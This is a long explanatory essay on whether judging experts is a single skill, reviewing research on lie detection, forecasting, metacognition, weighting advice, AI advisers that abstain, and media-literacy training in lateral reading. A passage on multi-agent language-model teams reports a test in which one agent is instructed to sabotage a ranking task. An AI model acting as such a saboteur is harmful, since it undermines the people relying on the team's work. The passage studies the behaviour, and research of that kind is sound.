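So something besides intelligence makes people good at several kinds of judgement about others. It could be attention to faces and voices, which might help Joan notice that a surgeon is uneasy but not that his knowledge is out of date.

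Murphy and Hall also report that some early tests of "social intelligence" correlated so strongly with general intelligence that critics thought they measured little else. One test gave people written descriptions of social situations and asked them to choose the most insightful interpretation. If a study of how people judge experts showed participants only written biographies, it might likewise end up testing how well participants read and reason.

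### Spotting liars

Lie detection is the clearest case of a skill in which people don't differ. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises a review by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo of 247 samples, covering 12,704 people who judged whether others were lying. Bond and DePaulo estimated how well people's results on some of the statements in a test predicted their results on the rest. On one measure, where 1 is perfect, the estimate was 0.22 for accuracy and 0.75 for the tendency to believe people. So people were fairly consistent in how much they trusted speakers, but not in how well they told liars from honest people.

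Bond and DePaulo also checked whether people who were good at recognising honest speakers were good at recognising liars. The correlation was −0.09. That alone doesn't rule out skill, because trusting people do well with honest speakers and badly with liars. This lowers the correlation and could cancel out the effect of a small real ability.

Law and colleagues tested whether understanding the words makes it harder to spot lies, because an earlier study had found that people with aphasia, who have trouble processing language, were better at it than others. They had 126 English-speaking students judge recordings of people speaking German. If some students were better at noticing a nervous voice or a false smile, the difference should have shown when they couldn't follow the words. The study found no meaningful differences in skill, and neither did a second study with 117 German speakers, who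 could follow the words.

The first of these studies used only twelve recordings. If people's true accuracy averaged 50% and varied by 5 points, a test that short would have a reliability of about 0.11, so it could easily have missed differences of that size. The analysis of more than 45,000 judgements is much harder to dismiss. In it, differences between judges explained less than 0.01% of the variance in accuracy, which, taken at face value, implies that people's true accuracy varies by less than half a percentage point.

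But people can't differ in skill at a task nobody can do. People do little better than chance at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, whereas Bower's evaluators, who worked from a few written descriptions, chose the better-informed person 65% to 74% of the time. People also spot lies better when they have something to check. Law and colleagues report that methods that analyse what a speaker says have raised accuracy to 71%, and that liars give more useful clues when interrogators wait until late to reveal evidence.

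The research on lying gives good reason to doubt that some people can tell an honest surgeon from a dishonest one by looking at him. It provides much less evidence about whether people differ in how well they check a surgeon's record, or whether those who check surgeons well also check economists well.

### Forecasting on many subjects

People differ much more in forecasting. The US intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), several research groups ran separate competitions on the same questions, which covered several subjects and time horizons from a few weeks to several months. One of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, put its best performers in elite teams each year and called these people superforecasters.

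The superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. If they had come top partly by luck, as a group they should have slipped back towards the average the next year, but they didn't, two years in a row. This is strong evidence that some people keep forecasting better than others, and it comes from a much longer test than most psychologists can give.

The forecasters' success is weaker evidence that they had a skill they could use elsewhere without help. The project explained their success partly by their abilities and ways of thinking, but also by practice, motivation and working with other good forecasters. An ordinary forecaster put in one of those teams might have improved too.

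The questions were also mostly about world affairs. A forecaster who understood how governments behave could use that knowledge on questions about elections, treaties and border disputes, but not on questions about surgery. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists factors associated with successful forecasting, in rough order of importance and confidence. Past performance "in the same broad domain" comes first, intelligence fifth and expertise in the subject sixth. The list leaves open how well someone's record on world affairs would predict the accuracy of their forecasts about medicine.

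*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) reports a pilot experiment in which 170 people took a set of cognitive tests and each made 15 forecasts on topics that included economics, politics and popular entertainment. The researchers averaged each person's scores over all the questions. This is a sensible way to find good forecasters, but someone who was excellent on films and poor on economics could get the same average as someone who was fairly good at both. With 15 questions spread over several topics, a separate score for each topic would be very unreliable, even though a forecast expressed as a range of probabilities carries more information than a choice between two answers.

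Some forecasting skills could plausibly work in any field. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes judgements that match the facts from coherent judgements, which obey the rules of probability and logic. If someone says there is a 30% chance that interest rates will rise and an 80% chance that they won't, Joan can tell that something is wrong without knowing any economics. A person who noticed incoherence in economists would also notice it in surgeons and engineers. But the two economists Joan reads could both be coherent and still disagree, so this skill would mainly help her reject bad economists.

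Forecasting involves judging experts. Few volunteers in a tournament know much about most of the countries they are forecasting, so they have to decide which reports and analysts to believe. They also have to work out how often similar events have happened and how to combine the evidence, and a single accuracy score doesn't separate these skills. To isolate the choice of experts, researchers could give forecasters only the conflicting predictions of several specialists and some information about each one. They could then change the subject from elections to drug trials and see whether the same people still did best.

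### Knowing when one is guessing

Joan would also judge experts better if she knew when her impression of them was just a guess. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* describes accurately assessing one's own competence and the adviser's as one of two core abilities for using advice well. Assessing one's own competence is part of metacognition, and psychologists have studied it in many kinds of task. In these studies, a person answers a series of questions and says how confident she is in each answer.

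Researchers separate how confident people are overall from how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, a difference much like that between general trustfulness and discernment. They also have to allow for how good people are at the task itself, which d′ measures. To do so, they calculate the d′ that would have produced a person's confidence ratings if the ratings had used all the information behind her answers. They divide this figure, called meta-d′, by her actual d′ to get her metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that her confidence uses all she knows, and a ratio of 0 means that she is as sure of her mistakes as of her correct answers.

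*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) measured this in 181 young adults in Grenoble. In four tasks of 40 questions each, the participants remembered pairs of words, judged which of two circles contained more dots, answered general knowledge questions, and did short sums with mixed-up letters and numbers.

The researchers calculated the correlations in two ways. The simpler way was to calculate each person's efficiency in each task and then correlate the scores. The other was to fit a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's efficiency and the correlations between tasks together and accounts for the uncertainty in each person's score.

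| Two tasks | Correlation between simple scores | Correlation in the hierarchical model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.10 | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.60) |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.05 | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.66) |
| Word pairs and letters with numbers | 0.18 | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.63) |
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.21 | 0.69 (0.36 to 0.94) |
| Dots and letters with numbers | 0.25 | 0.65 (0.35 to 0.89) |
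| General knowledge and letters with numbers | 0.12 | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.65) |

Knowing when you are right looks like a nearly separate skill in each task if you use the simple scores, but the model's estimates imply that the skills overlap a good deal. Mazancieux and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data in which they knew the true correlations. The model was more accurate with 40 questions per task, and the two methods did about equally well with 400. The model's higher estimates are therefore probably closer to the truth, although the intervals are wide and the researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data.

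Later studies have found some general ability but differ on how much. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* analysed ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 participants. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for the fewest underlying dimensions that can explain a set of correlations. They found evidence for only a weak general ability, with one cluster of perception tasks and another of thinking tasks.

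*Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025) is the study with the most bearing on Joan. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods in advance, then tested people on visual perception, memory for recent events, and factual knowledge of nutrition and of the global economy. Up to 15% to 20% of the variation in metacognition was common to different kinds of task, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. Intelligence and similar abilities didn't account for this overlap.

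The nutrition and economics quizzes had the lowest correlation of all, even though the researchers had matched them in difficulty and appearance. Lund and colleagues suggest that people may start with different beliefs about how much they know in each field. For example, someone who has read a lot about diets might wrongly assume that her hunches about food are sound and that her hunches about inflation are worthless.

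If this result holds up, it is a problem for the idea of a single skill, because people need experts in fields like nutrition and economics, not for looking at dots on a screen or remembering words from five minutes ago. A general ability that carries over between the dot and memory tasks but weakens between two fields of knowledge would be of limited use to someone choosing a dietitian and an economist. However, the participants were judging their own answers, and people who misjudge their own knowledge of economics may still be able to tell a careful economist from a careless one.

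People's overall confidence is much more consistent across tasks than their metacognitive efficiency. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, 473 people did two tasks. Their confidence levels correlated at 0.52 between the tasks, and their metacognitive efficiency correlated at 0.09. The researchers note that confidence levels are probably less noisy, which may explain part of the gap. But Bond and DePaulo found much the same pattern in lie detection, where people's trustfulness was far more consistent than their accuracy. So if Joan feels equally sure about her surgeon and her economist, that may only mean she is a confident person.

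## How much weight people give to expert advice

Once Joan has decided which engineer to believe, she still has to decide how far to change her mind. Suppose she guesses that repairing her foundations would take 100 hours of work, and the engineer estimates 150. Psychologists describe her response by the weight on advice, the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that she moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

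A weight of 0 means that she ignores the engineer, and a weight of 1 means that she adopts his estimate. If she settles on 115 hours, she has moved 15 of the 50 hours between their estimates, which is a weight of 0.3.

### The best weight

How far Joan should move depends on how accurate she and the engineer are. Suppose that neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The weight that makes her final estimate most accurate on average is then

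best weight = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

The variance is the square of the typical error. If Joan's guesses are typically wrong by 20 hours and the engineer's by 10, the best weight for the engineer's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8, and Joan's final estimate should be 140.

| Weight on advice | Joan's final estimate | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|
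| 0 | 100 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 115 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 150 | 10.0 |

By stopping at 115, Joan gets only about half of the available improvement. Moving halfway would get her nearly 80% of it, so she doesn't need to find the exact weight. Choosing a good adviser matters more. If the engineer's typical error were 40 hours, moving halfway would leave her with a typical error of 22.4 hours, and she would do better to ignore him.

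The formula changes if their errors are related, perhaps because Joan and the engineer have relied on the same misleading survey. Let r be the correlation between their errors:

best weight = (own variance − r × own error × adviser's error) / (own variance + adviser's variance − 2r × own error × adviser's error)

If Joan's typical error is 20, the engineer's is 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for her to put on his advice is 300 / 300, or 1. This happens if Joan makes all of the engineer's mistakes and adds some of her own. Her guess then contains nothing useful that his lacks, and she should drop it.

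This helps with the dispute between Grundmann, who wants laypeople to set their own reasons aside, and Lackey, who treats experts as advisers. Grundmann's advice is right when the expert has all the layperson's information, but Lackey's is better when the layperson knows something the expert doesn't, as Joan might if she had watched the crack for ten years.

When two people are equally accurate, the best weight on advice is 0.5 even if their errors are correlated, but the correlation makes the advice less useful. If both have typical errors of 20, averaging their estimates reduces the error to 14.1 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 19 if the correlation is 0.8.

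The size of the disagreement is also evidence about accuracy. If the errors follow bell curves, people with typical errors of 20 and 10 should differ by 50 or more only about once in 40 times, so Joan should suspect that one of them is less accurate than she assumed. People tend to give less weight to advice that is far from their own opinion, which makes sense only if they have good reason to think the adviser is the one who is wrong.

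### How far people move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets from 53 articles, covering 17,296 people. In a typical experiment, participants estimated something like the distance between two cities, saw an adviser's estimate and then gave a final answer. On average, they moved 39% of the way towards the advice.

The description participants heard of the adviser best predicted how far they moved toward the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Bailey and colleagues found no evidence that age, gender or living in an individualist culture made a difference, though few studies included children or people over 65.

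A weight of 0.5 is best only when the adviser is exactly as accurate as the person taking the advice, though researchers often treat it as the rational weight because averaging two imperfect estimates usually reduces error. By the simple formula, a weight of 0.48 is best if the adviser's typical error is 4% larger than one's own, and a weight of 0.32 if it is 46% larger. On average, then, participants treated people described as good advisers as if they were slightly less accurate than the participants themselves.

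People may have distinguished between good and poor advisers even less than these figures suggest. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature. Adjusting for this lowered the weight given to apparently good advisers from 48% to 41%, and to apparently poor ones from 32% to 29%. The usual scoring method also counts a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average weight.

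Bailey and colleagues conclude that people respond to how accurate an adviser seems, not to how accurate the advice is. Their evidence that people don't respond to the advice's actual accuracy is thin, because they could classify it for only 35% of their results and so left it out of the analysis that compared the main predictors. Participants in most of the studies also dealt with anonymous advisers through a computer, and they might respond differently to a surgeon they had met.

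The weight people give to advice also depends on how much they think they know. In an experiment described in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, participants with hard questions felt less confident than those with easy ones and gave advice more weight, although they didn't trust the adviser more. Under the formula, this is correct if harder questions increase a person's own error more than the adviser's. Someone who judges experts perfectly could therefore still give them too little weight because she overestimates her own knowledge.

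### Learning whom to trust without the answers

Joan may not find out for years whether an economist was right. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) tested whether people can learn which advisers are reliable without seeing the correct answers.

In the first experiment, 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for less than a fifth of a second and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each answer, the participant heard from one of four computer-generated advisers and could revise both the answer and their confidence in it. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was well calibrated, meaning she was always right when she sounded sure. The other was right equally often whether she sounded sure or not. All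 four sounded sure half the time, so participants couldn't succeed just by trusting the most confident one.

In a study by Pescetelli and Yeung, half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no such feedback. On average, participants trusted accurate and well-calibrated advisers more and changed their confidence more after hearing from them. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, but with 23 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference.

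Accuracy was a poor guide to which adviser was most useful. The calibrated adviser who was right only 60% of the time was always right when she sounded sure and wrong four times out of five when she didn't. Someone who believed her when she sounded sure and did the opposite when she didn't would have been right 90% of the time. No one could have done better than 80% by using the advice of the calibrated adviser who was right 80% of the time.

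Participants without feedback could tell the advisers apart by what Kitcher calls direct calibration, using how often each adviser agreed with them as a proxy for accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement, which takes many questions to notice.

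Counting agreements also makes every adviser look worse than she is, since even a perfect adviser would agree with this person only 70% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people correct for this by using their own confidence. An adviser who disagrees with an answer you are 95% sure of is probably wrong, but her disagreement tells you little about her if you were nearly guessing. People who learn mainly from the answers they are sure of can discover that an adviser is better than they are, because a good adviser will nearly always agree with those answers.

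### When agreement misleads

People can use agreement to judge an adviser's accuracy only if the adviser's mistakes are independent of their own. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, another 46 people met advisers whose accuracy and rate of agreement the researchers varied separately. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time. She agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong than right, so her support was weak evidence against the participant's answer. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed on 60% of questions, because she usually disagreed when the participant was wrong.

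Without feedback, participants said they trusted the advisers who agreed with them, whether or not those advisers were accurate, but accurate advisers still changed their confidence in their answers somewhat more. With feedback, accuracy strongly affected trust, but participants still trusted advisers more for agreeing with them.

The third experiment used advisers who were each correct about 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall. One tended to agree when participants were already sure, and another when they were unsure, which was more useful. Without feedback, participants gave the first adviser their highest trust ratings, although the difference between her ratings and the more useful adviser's could have been due to chance. Participants trusted her least when they received feedback.

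Jaquiery and Yeung found a similar pattern in their nine experiments on choosing advisers, with 360 participants in all. The participants either compared boxes of dots or answered questions about when historical events happened.

| Choice between two advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or less accurate: share choosing the more accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
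| More or less agreeable: share choosing the more agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate or agreeable: share choosing the accurate one | 54% | 49% | 83% |

The figures of 45%, 52%, 54% and 49% could all differ from 50% by chance. People may have failed to identify the more accurate adviser in the dates task without feedback because they knew so little history. They were right only 59% of the time, so the more accurate adviser agreed with them just 4 percentage points more often than the other did. They also had only 15 questions with each adviser to notice this difference.

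The averages in the bottom row are near 50%, but some people always chose the accurate adviser and others always chose the agreeable one. Jaquiery and Yeung think a preference for agreement might be a lasting trait. They couldn't check this because each person took part in only one experiment.

### Whether people are consistent

People seem to differ in how much they use other people's estimates, at least within one task. *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* describes the Berlin Estimate Adjustment Task as a reliable measure of this tendency. Participants look at a picture of a group of animals for six seconds and guess how many there are. They then see three other people's guesses and guess again. Their score is the weight they give to the average of those three guesses.

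The results are less stable when the adviser's honesty changes. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024), 39 people did the same task twice, two weeks apart. In each of 153 rounds, they bet on one of two colours after seeing a pie chart of the true odds and a video of an adviser recommending a colour. The adviser was helpful at first but later switched rapidly between helping and misleading them.

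Between the two sessions, the consistency score for how often participants followed the advice was below 0.5, where 1 is perfect consistency. The score for how often they bet on the likelier colour was 0.61. This looks like the reverse of lie detection, where people's trustfulness is much more stable than their accuracy. But participants could bet well by reading the pie chart, so consistent accuracy doesn't prove consistent judgement of the adviser. The 0.61 is also imprecise because there were so few participants, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Participants did one session in a brain scanner and the other wearing electrodes, which may have made them less consistent.

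People can follow advice without being influenced by it. Someone who bets on red after an adviser recommends red might have done so anyway. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking* accounted for this by hiding the adviser's choice in some rounds. It compared how often people made the same choice as the adviser when they could see that choice and when they couldn't. Only the difference between these two rates can be due to the advice.

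To find out whether the way people weight advice carries over from one task to another, researchers need to give the same people several tasks. Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025), in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, gave 177 people advice on both how old faces were and how trustworthy they looked. Comparing each person's weights in two such tasks could show whether some people are generally more willing to take advice, but not whether they are generally better at weighting it, because there is no correct answer to how trustworthy a face looks and so no best weight.

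Even when questions have correct answers, the average weight a person gives to advice measures general trustfulness more than discernment. Suppose C and D both have a typical error of 20. Each hears from a good adviser with a typical error of 10 and a poor one with a typical error of 40. All the errors are independent.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the good adviser | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight on the poor adviser | 0.5 | 0.2 |
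| Average weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical error after good advice | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| Typical error after poor advice | 22.4 | 17.9 |

C and D would get the same score on a test of how much people use advice, but only D gives each adviser the best weight. A study of the skill would have to compare each person's weights with the best weights in several fields, which none of these studies did.

### Deferring to an ideal consensus

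Some people think laypeople should give their own opinions almost no weight. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, defended this view in a public discussion in San Francisco in 2018. He thinks people should work out what an idealised consensus of experts would be and believe that, counting their own impressions no more than those of anyone else who is equally well informed. Among 100 equally informed people whose errors were independent, each person's first estimate would deserve 1% of the weight.

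In his main argument, Lewis asks people to imagine hearing their own opinion from a stranger. Suppose a stranger tells you he spent two hours searching the internet and concluded that Iraq has no chemical weapons. You would hardly change your mind, because many people have studied the question for much longer. Lewis argues that you shouldn't be any more impressed if you had done the searching yourself.

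Oliver Habryka, who works on online discussion platforms, agreed that other people's opinions are important evidence but asked who counts as an expert. If people should defer to those who have thought most about a question, perhaps they should ask theologians whether God exists. Lewis admitted this was a problem. He said that philosophers in general lean towards atheism while philosophers of religion lean towards belief, and that religious people may be more likely to study the philosophy of religion. Someone who knows what each group believes before choosing which one to consult can get whatever answer she wants.

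Habryka also thought it mattered whether he could see how people reached their opinions. If a friend explained her reasoning about Iraq and he knew she reasoned well, he might change his mind a great deal, even after hearing that many professors disagreed. He doubted the average professor of foreign relations was good at reasoning about probabilities. Lewis replied that the professors could probably give good reasons too if Habryka talked to them, and that Habryka should check his friends' track records before ranking them above experts.

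Both men could accept the best-weight formula and still disagree, because the formula takes each person's accuracy as given. Lewis thinks subject experts usually make much smaller errors than laypeople. Habryka thinks the errors depend heavily on general habits of reasoning, such as making a quick numerical estimate. He guessed that 5% to 15% of people often do this, and he expected them to judge better in almost every field. If he is right, Joan could look for the same habit in surgeons and economists. Lewis expected more knowledge to be specific to each field than Habryka did, though he accepted that some of successful forecasters' skills carry over.

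Lewis's argument is stronger for Joan, since she has no record of beating engineers at engineering. Habryka's is stronger in fields where the experts have no good record either. Habryka also worried that people who all defer to one another would create information cascades. In response to a related worry, that deferring would stop people from learning, Lewis suggested keeping two opinions, one from thinking the question through and another to act on after taking account of everyone else's views. This also helps with cascades, because if people reported the first opinion separately, others could use it as independent evidence.

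### AI advisers that sometimes stay silent

People also have to decide how much weight to give advice from an AI system. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI sometimes declines to give advice. They had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options, and whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended one of them.

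For some participants, the AI advised on every decision. Others were told that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it then gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers chose those two at random, so the advice it did give was no better as a result. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended an option the participant hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

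| How participants rated their own financial skill | Switched when the AI always advised | Switched when it had sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions to the silence was statistically significant. The small fall among people who rated themselves lower could have been due to chance. How often people's first answers were right didn't predict how they reacted, so their reaction seems to depend on how expert they feel.

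The silence seems to have kept self-rated experts willing to change their answers. Among those who always got advice, the rate of switching from a wrong first answer fell from 57% early on to 41% later, while among those who had experienced the silence it rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues think the silence spared participants the effort of weighing another recommendation. They did report less mental effort, but in the researchers' analysis that accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in switching.

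Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. They therefore weighted equally good advice differently depending on how expert they felt and how often the AI had given advice, though neither was evidence of the AI's accuracy.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also give an expert too little weight. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put language models in teams of four, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. In one task, the agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent the correct ranking from NASA and the reasons for it, so the best weight on that agent's ranking was 1.

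The teams' errors were 79% larger than the expert's when nobody said which agent was the expert, and 82% larger when the researchers told them. In a similar task about a fire at sea, the teams' errors were 56% and 59% larger. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human teams did about as well as their best member once they knew who it was.

The transcripts suggest that the agents knew whom to believe but compromised anyway. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit should stay low on the list because the team would land on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits would control the temperature. Another agent said these were valid points, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In the Moon task, teams did worse when agents compromised more and better when they deferred more. Larger teams also did worse relative to their expert.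 Compromising did protect teams from sabotage, since one agent instructed to ruin the ranking did little damage.

These tasks used small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also gave five sets of exam-style questions to teams that included stronger models, and report that these teams fell 6% to 41% short of their experts. That comparison is harsh because it treats whichever agent got each question right as the expert, a standard no single model could have reached.

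| Question set | Team, not told who the expert is | Team, told | Best single model | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

Teams that were told which agent was the expert on each question beat the best single model on four of the five sets, though each set had only 100 questions and some of the leads were small. On three of the sets, telling the team who the expert was closed more than half the gap to the highest possible score. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the agents' main problem is failing to use an expert they have already identified. That fits the Moon task, but on most of these questions, finding the expert seems to have been at least as much of a problem.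 The researchers could name the expert only because they had the answers, which a team working on a new question would not have.

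## Whether the skill can be taught and carried to new subjects

If people could learn one way of checking up on experts and use it on surgeons, economists and engineers, judging experts would be a single skill for practical purposes, even if nobody had an inborn talent for it. Researchers have looked for such a method mainly in how people judge websites. The task is similar because a reader who can't judge what a website says has to decide whether to believe the people behind it.

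### Fact-checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people think aloud as they judged live websites. Ten were professional fact-checkers, ten were historians with doctorates and university posts, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford.

In one task, participants compared articles that two groups of American children's doctors had published about bullying. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants judged minimumwage.com, which warned against raising wages. The site's parent called itself a non-profit research organisation, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created it. In a third task, participants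 had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security in California.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Verdict on the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Verdict on minimumwage.com, before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm, with a hint if needed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
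| Answer about the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact-checker thought the Academy's site was more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College's.

Historians learn to ask who wrote a document and why, so they had years of practice at asking the right question. But most of them looked for the answer on the page itself. Seven of the ten mentioned the references at the bottom of the College's article, and several took them as a reason to trust it. One historian spent nearly three minutes of the lawsuit task reading a court document that contained nothing about who was paying. Another tried to look up minimumwage.com, but typed the name as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

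A well-practised skill at judging sources largely failed to carry over from paper archives to the web, which suggests that such skills may not spread by themselves. The fact-checkers' results are more encouraging, because one method worked for them on medicine, wages and a lawsuit. The two historians who worked like fact-checkers on the first task also did so on the second.

The groups were small, and the fact-checkers were doing something close to their daily work. Wineburg and McGrew also accept that other websites might have produced different results. Two of the three tasks involved organisations whose websites gave a misleading impression of them, which suits people who investigate organisations. The method might have helped less with an honest, independent group that had got its science wrong.

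### How lateral reading works

The fact-checkers left a page almost at once to see what other sources said about whoever was behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Suppose Joan finds an article in favour of spinal fusion on the website of the Council for Better Backs, an invented organisation. She could check it like this:

1. She glances at the article to see who published it. She doesn't study its arguments yet, because she can't judge them.
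2. She opens the "About" page, which describes the council as an independent non-profit. The council wrote this itself, so she doesn't rely on it.
3. In a new tab, she searches for the council's name in quotation marks, which keep the words together, and adds the word "funding".
4. She reads through the whole page of results before clicking on any, and skips those the council wrote.
5. She opens an encyclopedia entry and follows a footnote to a newspaper report, which says that a maker of spinal implants pays for the council.
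6. She looks for confirmation that doesn't come from the newspaper, and finds the payment in the company's annual report.
7. She goes back to the article knowing who paid for it, or looks for advice from someone who doesn't sell implants.

Joan still doesn't know whether fusion would help her. She has learned that the article is weak evidence, because the council would probably have recommended fusion either way.

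### Teaching it in schools

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary teachers could teach the method. In high-school government classes in one urban American school district, 271 students had six lessons of about an hour each over three months, while 228 others had their usual lessons. The students who were taught the method improved significantly more at judging online content.

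*It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that the trained students doubled their scores but still earned only half of the possible points, so they must have started with about a quarter. They took the second test by the end of the semester, so the study offers little evidence of how long the improvement lasted. The lessons took place in spring 2019, before students could ask ChatGPT who was behind a website.

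The lessons taught students when to trust a source as well as when to doubt one. In a sample lesson that Wineburg and colleagues published, the teacher first points out what might put students off the Against Malaria Foundation's website, such as its plain design and requests for money. Students then read laterally and find that independent reviewers rate the charity highly. Next, they check a doctor with more than 280,000 Twitter followers and find that he sells supplements and that US regulators have warned him about illegal claims for his products.

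The test was less balanced. In four of its six tasks, the student had to see why a source didn't deserve trust, so someone who had only become more suspicious could have gained points. In the other two, the student had to choose the more trustworthy of two sources, and suspicion alone wouldn't have helped.

The test materials were new but resembled those used in class. Both before and after the course, the task that tested lateral reading used a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies. In class, students had practised on minimumwage.com, which also hid an industry's interests. The study therefore shows that students could apply the method to a new subject, but not that they could apply it to a new kind of deception.

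Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied a similar course in Canada that 2,278 students completed (*Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*). Only 316 of those students were in classes with a comparison group taught by the same teacher.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources, with 17,120 participants in total. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations. Courses in lateral reading had the largest average effect, at 0.55, but their lead over the other methods was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect also depended on what the researchers measured.

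| What the studies measured | Effect, in standard deviations | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person would beat |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about sources | 0.52 | 70% |
| Searching for information | 0.51 | 69% |
| Reasoning about sources | 0.42 | 66% |
| Judging whether a source is credible | 0.29 | 61% |

The last column assumes that scores follow bell curves. Training improved people's searches more than their verdicts, and Joan needs the right verdict. Results also varied widely. Based on the range Fendt and colleagues give for new studies, about one course in seven would be expected to do slight harm.

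The true average may also be lower because of publication bias. Fendt and colleagues think such bias is unlikely, but in one of their checks, about 51% of the published results were statistically significant, compared with an estimated 16% if researchers had published everything they found.

The advantage from training may also fade. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports an experiment with 2,666 adults in Germany. Some learned lateral reading to judge news outlets, and others learned to search for evidence about particular claims. Both groups became slightly better at telling good information from bad, although some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, everyone had improved, including the people who had learned neither method, perhaps because taking the test was good practice. The researchers could no longer detect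 a difference between the groups.

Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2023) found a more lasting effect in *Debunking “Fake News” on Social Media*. Correcting a false story helped people only with that story, but a short lesson in media literacy helped them tell true from false more generally, and the benefit was still present two weeks later.

### When searching makes people more gullible

Searching online can make untrained people more likely to believe false or misleading news. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, usually within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers decided which articles were true. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online raised the share of false or misleading articles they believed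 from about 30% to 36%.

In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false called it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to calling it false.

Searching also made people believe more of the true articles, so a fair assessment has to compare the two changes.

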